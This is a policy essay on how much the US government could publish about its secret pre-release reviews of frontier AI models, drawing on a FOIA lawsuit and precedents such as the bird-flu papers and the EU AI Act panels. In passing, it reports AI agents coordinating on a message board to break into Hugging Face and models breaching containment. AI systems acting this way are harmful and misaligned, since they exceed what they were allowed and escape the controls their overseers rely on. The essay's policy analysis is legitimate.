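- **Duration:** how long the review took and how long the measure will last

Officials should have to say, for each part of the information, who could misuse it, how, and until when. If they cannot describe any harm, they should publish it. If the harm will end at a known point, such as when a software company repairs a flaw, they should publish it then. If only some details are dangerous, they can remove those and publish the rest, or publish a summary. Embarrassment does not count as harm, and President Obama's 2009 order on classified information barred officials from classifying anything to prevent embarrassment.

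If a model took control of a particular brand of hospital pump during a test, publishing how it did so would give attackers a method to copy until the manufacturer fixed the pump, but disclosing that the review took 21 days would not help them.

Deciding part by part what to publish can fail because facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together. If officials review only two models in a year, a rival government may be able to infer from the length of each review which model worried them. Officials should therefore look at the whole set of facts before publishing any of it. But almost any fact could reveal something when combined with others, so officials who withhold one for this reason should have to describe what they fear the combination would reveal. Waiting a few months to publish, or combining several reviews in one figure, will often be enough to prevent the problem.

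### What the United States could publish about its reviews

De Mooy accepts that it is reasonable for the government to review frontier models before release, and that some technical details should stay classified. She would judge the American framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it:

1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
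3. Who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public be told, and when?

Trump's order describes the reviews, so their existence is already public. It is harder to say whether officials should announce a review of a particular model. An announcement could attract spies to the developer's computers and reveal its launch plans to competitors. Both dangers shrink once the model is on sale, so officials could confirm the review then.

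Publishing the legal basis would help companies and courts a great deal and do almost no harm, since a foreign hacker gains nothing from knowing which statute an American official relied on. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive, using an export-control power that nobody had used before to control access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in a lawsuit over the framework. A company with 90 minutes to respond needs to know immediately which legal power the government is using. Officials can publish the legal basis while keeping their lawyers' advice private.

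De Mooy points to export controls as a model for the criteria. For decades the United States has published technical limits for sensitive products, such as an encryption key's length in bits or a computer's performance. A company could look up the limit and work out its obligations, while the government kept its own assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests that officials could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review, along with a simple measure developers could use to judge whether to expect one.

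The comparison with export controls is useful but imperfect. An engineer knows the length of an encryption key before selling the product, but a developer has to test a model to learn how well it can hack, and the government's tests may give a different answer. The amount of computing used in training is easier to know in advance, and thresholds have been set at 10²⁶ operations (an earlier federal one) and 10²⁵ (the EU's). But De Mooy notes that developers can plan their training to stay under a threshold, that more efficient methods achieve the same ability with less computing, and that cheap additional training can make a finished model more dangerous. She would therefore use computing power to decide which models to examine, but never as a measure of risk by itself. Export controls thus support publishing the threshold used to screen models and the general categories of danger. They offer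 weaker support for publishing the exact score that makes a model covered, because a developer could train a model to fall just below it.

By De Mooy's count, roughly 100 organisations had early access in August. Publishing the full list might help a thief decide whose accounts to attack, and would show which hospitals had no head start on repairs. Publishing the criteria for joining the list is much safer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does. If running an emergency department were one of the criteria, a rural hospital could see that it qualified and complain if officials turned it down. The government could also publish the number of partners in each industry immediately, and their names after the model's general release.

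The case for secrecy is strongest for the test methods. Publishing the questions would help adversaries and let a developer train its model to pass. Officials can still describe the quality of the testing, including how many tasks they set, whether they switched off the model's safeguards and whether anyone repeated the tests. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA Director helps to set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It wants government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models as well. Those centres take no money from AI developers, but they depend on the government, so their approval would be better evidence that a company had not influenced a review than that officials had judged the model correctly.

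Much of the evidence is dangerous to publish only for a time. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on its models' July break-in at Hugging Face and why its safeguards had failed. The same day METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations invited by OpenAI to investigate, published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the AI agents' activity. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Protect Democracy uses these reports to argue that the field learns from prompt disclosure. A government might reasonably wait longer before disclosing a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use, because they all have to install the repair first. But American officials seem to be moving towards publishing nothing. According to De Mooy, days after Trump signed the order the administration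 reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop issuing public reports on the models it assesses.

Officials can hardly hide the withdrawal of a model, because its customers notice within minutes, but they can hide the reason for it, and they can hide milder outcomes completely. De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of five ways: the model proceeds, it proceeds with conditions, the developer limits its release, officials delay it for a set time to gather evidence, or they restrict it under a named legal power. The developer would receive a written explanation, with only narrow security deletions, and could appeal to a different government authority. A shorter notice could be enough for the public, but it would need careful wording, because the benchmark covers only hacking and a company could mislead its customers by advertising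 that its model had "passed" a government safety review.

Disclosing how long a restriction lasts is about as harmless as disclosing its legal basis. The order allows "up to 30 days", but De Mooy found that the restricted release of GPT-5.6 left it unclear when that period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens at the end. Officials could publish rules on all three in advance. De Mooy would let the developer release the model when the period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it.

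De Mooy proposes that, at a minimum, officials publish annual figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided. They would also give Congress unclassified summaries and promptly notify the public, with reasons, whenever a review leads to a restriction. Under her proposal, officials who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and if they kept failing, the process would lapse unless legislators renewed it.

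| Part | What the US has made public | Main harm from disclosure | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The process, but not each review | Spying; revealing launch plans | Each review, after the model's release |
| Legal basis | The June order, but not the legal analysis behind it | Almost none; less candid legal advice | The power used, on the day |
| Criteria | Hacking ability as the subject; no threshold or partner criteria | Developers aiming just below the line | Categories of danger, a screening measure and partner criteria |
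| Test methods | Nothing beyond the fact that they are classified | Cheating; revealing what the tests miss | The number and quality of the tests |
| Evidence | No regular reports | Helping attackers until companies repair the flaws | A summary at the time; details after repair |
| Outcome | No regular notice | Small, once the measure takes effect | A short notice with reasons |
| Duration | A limit of 30 days | Almost none | Rules in advance; actual length afterwards |

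### The dispute over the unpublished framework

The June order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework that governs the rest of the process. A White House official told reporters on 3 August that unclassified material was not necessarily something to "broadcast" to everyone. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was supposed to cover how the government protects a developer's model from theft, including by its own employees, and which partners get early access. The details on guarding the model could help a thief, but officials could remove them and publish the rest.

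On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology headed the list, and the other signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government. They conceded that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They argued that Congress also needed this information because it was working on AI laws.

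Their most distinctive argument was that if only the largest AI companies see the rules, those companies can plan around them, and the government may end up entrenching their position. Some evidence supports this. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft before the August deadline, although Semafor's sources disagreed. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, though *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) found that a variety of smaller companies attended the 4 August meeting.

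Most of the companies left out are probably at only a small disadvantage. Many have models that are probably too weak to qualify for review, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, or release open models, which the framework exempts. The disadvantage matters more to a company about to reach the frontier, which has to decide when to hire staff and promise customers a launch date. Secrecy could also weaken the reviews. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies officials had not briefed might decline to take part because they knew too little about the process.

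The government has a serious case for some secrecy. In a Semafor column of 5 August, the technology journalist Reed Albergotti wrote that the public should not fear that the government is hiding something important, because it has little to hide yet. Nobody can certify a model as safe, and private laboratories know more about AI safety than officials do. He thinks the reviews mainly give the government a head start on new models, which could be valuable for hacking and for defending against it, and that officials would want to keep that work private anyway. He acknowledged that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret, and that reviewing AI models in secret does not inspire confidence.

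The head start is a good reason to hide what the NSA learns from a model and how it uses that knowledge, but not to hide the length of a review or the conditions for becoming a partner. A better reason for wider secrecy is that companies take part voluntarily. A developer might refuse to submit a model if its customer list or launch plans could become public, and the government would then learn nothing. That justifies protecting what companies hand over, but the government can publish its own rules without breaking a promise to anyone.

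### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, tried to obtain the rules under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. On 7 August it asked four agencies for the full text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews. It asked the same about GOLD EAGLE, the group through which companies share information about software flaws. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director responded substantively, saying that limited resources would delay its answer beyond 20 days, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

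Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, asking the court to order the release of the records by 30 September. It did not request the benchmark, the threshold or any other classified information. It asked for the September deadline because officials were applying the rules to new models every few weeks and Congress was deciding whether to renew the liability protections that GOLD EAGLE relies on. Judges have sometimes set such deadlines when records would otherwise arrive too late for a public debate. In 2006, for example, a court ordered faster processing of records on the legal justification for President Bush's warrantless wiretapping while Congress was holding hearings on the wiretapping.

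In mid-September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government responded on 30 October by withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. The government did provide an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes.

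| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; another law that protects the information; privileged internal communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; another law that protects the information; confidential business information |

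The other law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share with the government about cyber threats. The government said it had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists. This is a plausible reason to withhold the names, but not the criteria for choosing them. Officials were also already approving partners on 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework.

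The grounds for withholding all seven pages of the framework are harder to accept. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, yet in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, which Obama's order allowed even after a request, but only document by document and with a senior official involved. The exemption for internal communications does not fit easily either. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the protection for internal deliberation does not normally cover rules that an agency has adopted and applies. The White House had also already gone through the framework with companies. A claim that it was a presidential communication would be harder to defeat, because that privilege can cover finished documents.

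The law also requires agencies to release any harmless portion that they can reasonably separate from the rest. The government said no such portion existed. But some of the framework presumably repeats the public June order, so a judge could reasonably ask for a page-by-page explanation. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions. Even if the requesters won completely, officials would already have applied the rules to several models, which is a good reason to require publication by law instead of relying on requests.

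### Debating encryption without the secrets

Officials who keep evidence secret often imply that their critics would agree with them if they could see it. The United States had a chance to test this during a dispute over encryption in the 1990s. The Clinton administration wanted companies to adopt the Clipper chip, which scrambled telephone calls but let the government hold spare keys. The chip's encryption method was classified. The government also restricted exports of strong encryption, arguing that such exports would make it harder to gather intelligence abroad.

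Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. The council's 16-member committee included Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA, and Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography and a longstanding critic of the agency. Thirteen members obtained security clearances and received secret briefings. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the committee concluded that the country could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified material, which mattered to particular operations but was not essential to understanding the policy as a whole. It also recommended that the government gradually relax the export controls, which the government largely did over the next four years.

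The finding is credible because most of the committee's members had seen the secrets, and some had spent their careers protecting them, while an outside critic could only guess that the secrets were unimportant. But the committee was judging a general policy, which changes slowly. A judgment about whether one model can break into hospital networks may depend almost entirely on a secret test result. The study therefore supports publishing legal powers and criteria more strongly than it supports publishing evidence.

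A similar panel could settle much of the argument over the American framework. Congress could have it read the seven pages, the benchmark and several completed reviews, and then report publicly which parts people need in order to debate the policy. The panel would not have to reveal the parts it thought should stay secret.

### Publishing the rules for secret software flaws

The closest precedent is how the government handles software flaws that it discovers before the maker does. If an intelligence agency finds a flaw in a popular phone, it can tell the manufacturer, which will repair it, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. Keeping quiet leaves the phone's other users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The United States chooses between the two through an internal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

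For years the public knew very little about how the US government decided whether to disclose software flaws it knew about. In April 2014 Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protected much of the internet, and had kept it secret. The government denied this, and a White House official published a general account of how it made such decisions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued that July for documents about the process. The government released a heavily censored version in September 2015 and a fuller one in January 2016.

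In November 2017 the White House published a complete charter for the process. It names the agencies that take part, explains how they settle disagreements and lists the factors they weigh, such as how many people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. It does not identify any specific flaws. The lawsuit was probably not the only cause of this openness. Criminals and foreign hackers had been exploiting a flaw that the NSA had kept secret for years, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it and disrupted British hospitals.

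The charter shows that a government can publish its criteria while protecting evidence, even when the evidence consists of working ways to break into computers. A framework for reviewing AI models could follow it closely but should avoid its gaps. Flaws that the government obtains under certain agreements with companies or foreign partners can be left out of the process, and outsiders do not know how many are. Similarly, a later unclassified annual report, for 2023, gave the number of flaws the government had disclosed, 39, but not the number it had kept secret. For AI, a count of approved models would mean little without the number that officials had restricted or exempted.

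### Openness laws and a national security AI commission

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, whose 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission worked mostly in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, asked for its records and sued in September 2019.

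That December, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in *EPIC v. NSCAI* that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so it had to process requests for its records. In June 2020 he ruled that it was also subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so it had to open its meetings and papers to the public. He rejected the government's argument that a body could not be both an agency and an advisory committee, finding nothing in the laws to prevent it. The commission then held public meetings and published more of its material, though it could still close discussions of classified matters.

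The case shows that working on national security does not by itself exempt a body from openness laws. The exemptions apply to particular records and discussions. Protect Democracy cites the case in the framework lawsuit. But the rulings depended on how Congress had set up the commission, and a president who wants secrecy can choose a different structure. The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover groups made up entirely of federal officials, so Trump's AI task force probably falls outside it, however often its members meet companies. A law that creates an AI review body should therefore state which openness rules apply, so that civil society groups don't have to spend months in court finding out.

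### Announcing a weakness but withholding the method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

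Governments had begun to act before the statement. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch immediately. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed after a briefing from the Americans that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but it saw no immediate threat.

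The division was sensible in most respects. The public learned that a problem exists, how urgent it is and what to do about it. Publishing the method would have helped attackers at once, while banks and government offices need years to replace their cryptography. Confirmation from a second government also made the announcement easier to believe. However, the British agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans, and independent mathematicians could not check it.

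Leaving out the names of the algorithms was a closer call. Naming them would tell rival researchers where to look, and a capable team with a good AI model might then find the weakness itself. But without the names, a hospital can't tell which systems to replace first, and rumours spread. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, even though the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. If officials already know that a widely used system is safe, saying so publicly would reassure its users and give attackers relatively little help.

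Anthropic had handled a different discovery more openly on 30 November, when it published four papers about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards. One described a new attack in full. A panel of cryptographers found that it did not break the US standards but expected others to improve the attack, and the US standards agency said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. Because the method was public, outsiders could check both judgements. For the withheld methods, the companies and governments could at least commit to a date for people who did not make the original decision to review whether secrecy is still necessary. They could also let a few independent cryptographers with clearances examine the findings now and state publicly whether the assurances are justified.

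## Setting the powers that participants hold

An adviser can hold a clearance and read every test result but still have no way to change what officials do next. The adviser's influence depends on the powers attached to the role, which can range from hearing about a decision in advance to blocking it.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the American housing department, published the best-known ranking of such powers in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). The ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over or correct their attitudes. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can get information and give their views, but officials keep the right to decide, so Arnstein called all three tokenism. Citizens have real power only on the top three. In a partnership they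 bargain with officials, and under delegated power or citizen control they hold most of the seats or run the programme themselves.

Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation fits secret decisions badly. She took her examples from urban renewal, anti-poverty work and Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. Residents could see which streets officials meant to clear, so she could assume that they knew what the dispute was about. In a closed review of an AI model, a member with a vote but no test results would rank above an observer with full access and no vote, despite knowing less. The top rung, citizen control, also requires a community with a fair claim to control the decision, such as the tenants of a housing project. No group of citizens could claim to control a frontier model on behalf of everyone it affects.

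Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, but her main warning still applies. She argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, reprinted by Connection Newspapers, that participation without power lets officials claim that they considered all sides while only some benefit. Secrecy makes that claim harder to check.

### Six powers and their costs

For escalation decisions, a more useful scale runs from notice to a veto.

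| Power | What it can change | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Being told | Whether people can prepare for a measure or object to it | Some extra risk of a leak |
| Advising | The facts and arguments that officials have in front of them | Participants' time; the decision may look more widely supported than it is |
| Getting a written answer | Whether officials deal with the advice; what courts, legislators and later reviewers can check | Staff time; formulaic answers; secrets to remove |
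| Starting a formal review | Whether officials examine a model at all | Staff taken off other work; misuse by rivals or campaigners |
| Delaying | Whether new evidence can arrive, or a legislature can act, before the decision | Any harm that continues in the meantime |
| Vetoing | The outcome | Unelected people can overrule elected ones; companies have a strong reason to put pressure on them |

A duty to give reasons requires the decision-maker to answer advice in writing. The US Energy Department has had this duty for its nuclear weapons plants since the late 1980s. When the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small independent agency of experts, makes a recommendation, the Secretary of Energy must state publicly, normally within 45 days, whether the department accepts it. The Secretary can refuse but must explain why. In a secret AI review, officials could write a full answer for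 cleared advisers and a shorter one for the public.

Officials can avoid giving reasons by never taking up a question, because they then receive no advice to respond to. Giving participants a right to start a formal review prevents this. But a company could use the right to delay a competitor, and a campaign group could demand a review of every new model. The right therefore needs stated grounds and a minimum level of support, such as a third of a panel's members.

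The harm a delay does depends on what is delayed. If a panel holds up the release of a model for two weeks, the developer loses sales and hospitals wait longer for a tool that could find their weak points. If the panel holds up a withdrawal, anyone already misusing the model gets two more weeks. It also matters whether the step can be reversed. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The case for letting outsiders delay a step, for a fixed number of days, is therefore strongest when the step is irreversible and weakest when it is an emergency restriction.

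The main difference between a veto and a delay is that a veto has no time limit. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, could stop DNA experiments for months because voters could remove its members, but voters would have no such check on an advocacy group that held a veto over a national government.

### The chemical weapons dialogue

In the 1980s the US Army planned to burn the country's chemical weapons, which it kept at nine sites. It held public meetings nearby, and the largest crowd came to the one in Madison County, Kentucky, home of the Blue Grass Army Depot. Some residents had not known that the weapons were there. One woman asked what would be left after burning them, and the Army's representatives couldn't answer. The National Academies' *Review Criteria for Successful Treatment of Hydrolysate* (2015) quotes a participant who recalled that many people had arrived sceptical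 but not necessarily opposed, and that after this exchange they began to think the plan might be a very bad idea.

In 1991 activists from the nine sites formed the Chemical Weapons Working Group. Its Kentucky members had wanted the Army to send the weapons to Utah, until they talked to people in Utah, who did not want them either. The coalition came to support destroying the weapons where they were, in closed systems that would not release smoke.

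The Army kept to incineration until 1996, when Congress froze the money for building destruction plants at Blue Grass and at Pueblo, Colorado, and ordered the Army to demonstrate at least two alternatives. A new programme, Assembled Chemical Weapons Assessment, took on this work. It set up a formal dialogue with the public in 1997, as one of its first acts.

The dialogue had 32 participants from the affected communities and states, who met 13 times over five years. The Keystone Center, a nonprofit that mediates policy disputes, ran the meetings. Participants helped set technical and social criteria for comparing technologies, assessed the candidate technologies against those criteria, and advised on which sites each would suit.

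The ranking was the difficult part because the companies' bids were confidential. Officials would compare them in a closed room, and participants worried that officials might quietly adjust the agreed criteria there. The solution was the Citizens' Advisory Technical Team, a group of four dialogue members and a consultant. They signed confidentiality agreements, watched the procurement from inside and helped evaluate the test results, though they did not rank the technologies. They could not tell the other participants exactly what had happened, but they could report whether the process had seemed legitimate and whether officials had used the criteria and weights as agreed.

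Doug Hindman, who later chaired Kentucky's citizens' commission, told the National Academies that the team was critical because it gave the other participants confidence in the shortened list. He also recalled that the government chose the four observers, which could have ruined the arrangement if the other participants had not trusted them. Letting the participants in the dialogue choose the observers would have been safer.

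The programme tested six technologies, starting with three in 1999. One was a plasma arc, which breaks chemicals apart with extreme heat. The other two first neutralised the agent with water or a caustic solution, which leaves a liquid called hydrolysate that still needs treatment. One of them then fed the hydrolysate to bacteria, and the other treated it with supercritical water oxidation, which destroys organic chemicals in water at very high temperature and pressure. Congress then ordered tests of three more: an electrochemical process, a method using sodium dissolved in ammonia, and a combination of neutralisation, supercritical water and hot hydrogen gas. All but the plasma arc and the sodium method qualified for further design work.

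The Defense Department chose neutralisation for both sites. At Pueblo, which held mustard agent, bacteria treated the hydrolysate. Colorado's citizen representative described this treatment in *Presentation to 20th Conference of States Parties (CSP)* (Kornelly, 2015). At Blue Grass, which held nerve agent, the plan was to use supercritical water oxidation. Engineers built the equipment, but managers eventually decided not to use it and sent the hydrolysate to a commercial plant in Texas.

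Local commissions replaced the national dialogue once officials had chosen the technologies. Kentucky's governor appointed nine people. Some participants thought this group was too narrow, so they created a larger board that added about 15 members from hospitals, emergency services, universities, civil rights groups and elsewhere. These bodies continued to influence decisions. For example, X-rays showed that roughly 60% of the mustard shells at Blue Grass would not drain properly. After studying the problem for two and a half years, the commission agreed to a process that destroys shells with explosives, because it judged the alternative more dangerous for workers.

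Much of the praise for the dialogue comes from participants and from Keystone, which ran it. Better evidence of its influence is that the Army, after years of insisting on incineration, didn't build an incinerator at either site. But the citizens' advice mattered partly because Congress had frozen the construction money, so the Army couldn't ignore the advice and start building.

The process was also slow. The Army finished destroying the weapons at the other seven sites by January 2012. The Department of Defense did not announce the end of the programme until July 2023, more than eleven years past the treaty deadline. Funding gaps and engineering problems caused part of the delay, so public participation does not account for all of it. But the delay left people in Kentucky and Colorado living beside ageing weapons, and some containers at Blue Grass were deteriorating.

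The observer team would transfer to AI better than any other part of this case, because it could provide the outside check on consistency that Executive Order 14409 lacks.

### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had to give advice much faster, about information that could help someone start a pandemic. Its members were mainly scientists, not civil society representatives. The health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members for their expertise, and the charter in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists "public perspective" as one of 21 further fields the secretary may draw on. The case is good evidence of what advice can achieve, but weak evidence of how patients' groups or citizens chosen by lot would use the same power.

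In the autumn of 2011 the board reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread in humans. Health officials needed to know this was possible, but the papers also identified the mutations, which someone could copy.

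In December the board recommended publishing the general conclusions and leaving out the methods and other details needed to repeat the work. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agreed and passed this advice to the authors and journals, who were free to ignore it (NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011)). Board members called the recommendation a first (CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*). The journals waited while the government looked for a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. The government concluded that it could not create one quickly, if at all.

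In February 2012, the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their findings at a World Health Organization meeting, and they then revised their papers. HHS called the board back for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March. Members questioned the researchers, heard unpublished evidence about the virus in the wild and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12–6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

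NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They thought the papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term and might help health workers spot dangerous strains. They also feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to withhold health information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's modified virus spread through the air and appeared to be as harmful as the original strain. They doubted the data would be of much immediate use, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

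On 19 April Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, announced that he and the health secretary accepted the new advice. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins* (2012), he explained the decision in much the same terms as the board's majority. The Dutch government held a stronger power, because it required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending out his paper. It granted the licence later that month.

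Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained to NIH that its officials had designed the agenda and the list of speakers to produce the result. He thought the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments had a conflict of interest because they did the same kind of research. He said nobody from frontline flu control had spoken, and he called the classified briefing one of the most useless he had ever heard. But he did not suggest a sinister motive (CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012); Osterholm's research centre publishes the outlet).

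Amy Patterson of NIH wrote in reply that members had received the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and that her staff could find no comment from him on it. She added that officials from the agriculture department and the World Health Organization had represented flu surveillance, and that many members had found the briefing thorough (CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012)).

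The public cannot tell who was right, because the meeting was closed. The dissenters lacked control over the evidence that the board heard. A duty to give reasons would have done little for them, because the government followed the board's advice and explained itself both times. Under the present charter, an NIH employee still calls the meetings and approves every agenda. An AI panel should instead let a third of its members add an agenda item or call a witness. The six dissenters, out of 18 members who voted, would have been just enough to qualify.

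The pause was valuable because it let the authors produce data that persuaded most of the board, and publication could wait. A veto held by the six dissenters would have kept Fouchier's details secret for longer. Nobody is known to have used the published paper to cause an outbreak. This is mild evidence for the majority's view, though an attack might have been unlikely in any given year even if the dissenters were right.

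### The European Union's two bodies

The EU's AI Act splits advisory work between two bodies. One has seats for civil society and gives opinions when officials ask for them. The other can warn about a particular model without being asked, but its members are experts who represent only themselves.

Article 67 of the act created the advisory forum. The European Commission, the EU's executive, chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, academia and civil society, according to the Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. These members serve two-year terms, renewable once. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three standards organisations are permanent members. The forum writes opinions when asked by the Commission or by the AI Board, where national governments are represented.

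The EU AI Act Advisory Forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later civil society groups were still asking when the selection would finish (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, 2026). The Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026. By then the forum had missed important work, including on guidelines for high-risk AI systems (ECNL, *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*). A right to give advice gives participants little influence if officials can draft the rules before appointing them.

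At its second meeting, on 16 November, the forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial ones. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models, presented topics it wanted advice on. Members then discussed either AI companions or AI agents (European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). These are general policy subjects, and nothing suggests that the forum has yet advised on restricting a particular model.

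The scientific panel, set up under Article 68, is closer to escalation decisions. Article 90 lets it send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or when a model appears to meet the legal conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and ask the developer to act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). It can even require the developer to withdraw the model, but the act does not oblige it to use any of these powers after an alert.

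Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a majority, 31 of the 60 members, must approve it. Only a third, or 20 members, must agree to ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The AI Office can reject such a request if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, or foresees a risk to data security. The regulation also requires members to publish their interests and bars them from working for an AI developer, or from any contract with one that could affect their independence.

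The Commission announced the 60 members of the AI Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026. Most work at universities, and the rest come from organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society (European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës the vice-chair. A member from a nonprofit serves in a personal capacity and cannot take instructions from the nonprofit, so the nonprofit has no seat of its own.

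The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. By 25 November, two days after the panel's second regular meeting, the Commission had reported no formal alert (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). So far the panel has usefully helped officials with a review already under way, but this doesn't show whether it can make them take up a question they hadn't planned to consider.

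Civil society has one indirect way to use the alert. If at least three panel members ask, the chair may request a hearing at which outside groups give evidence for an alert, and the Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded. A patients' association that had found a dangerous flaw in a model would need to convince three experts to seek a hearing and 31 to send an alert. The EU could make this easier by letting a set share of the forum's non-commercial members put a question to the panel and receive a written answer. The experts would still judge the evidence.

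### When a duty to give reasons is enough

The right to a written answer is enough for decisions that officials make often and can easily change, such as the choice of trusted partners. Suppose an advisory panel recommends early access for rural hospitals, and officials refuse in writing because those hospitals lack the staff to use the model safely. The hospitals can hire or share staff and apply again. If officials then admit a city hospital with the same problem, the panel can point to their earlier answer. Each answer limits what officials can plausibly argue next time, so a fairly weak power becomes stronger with use.

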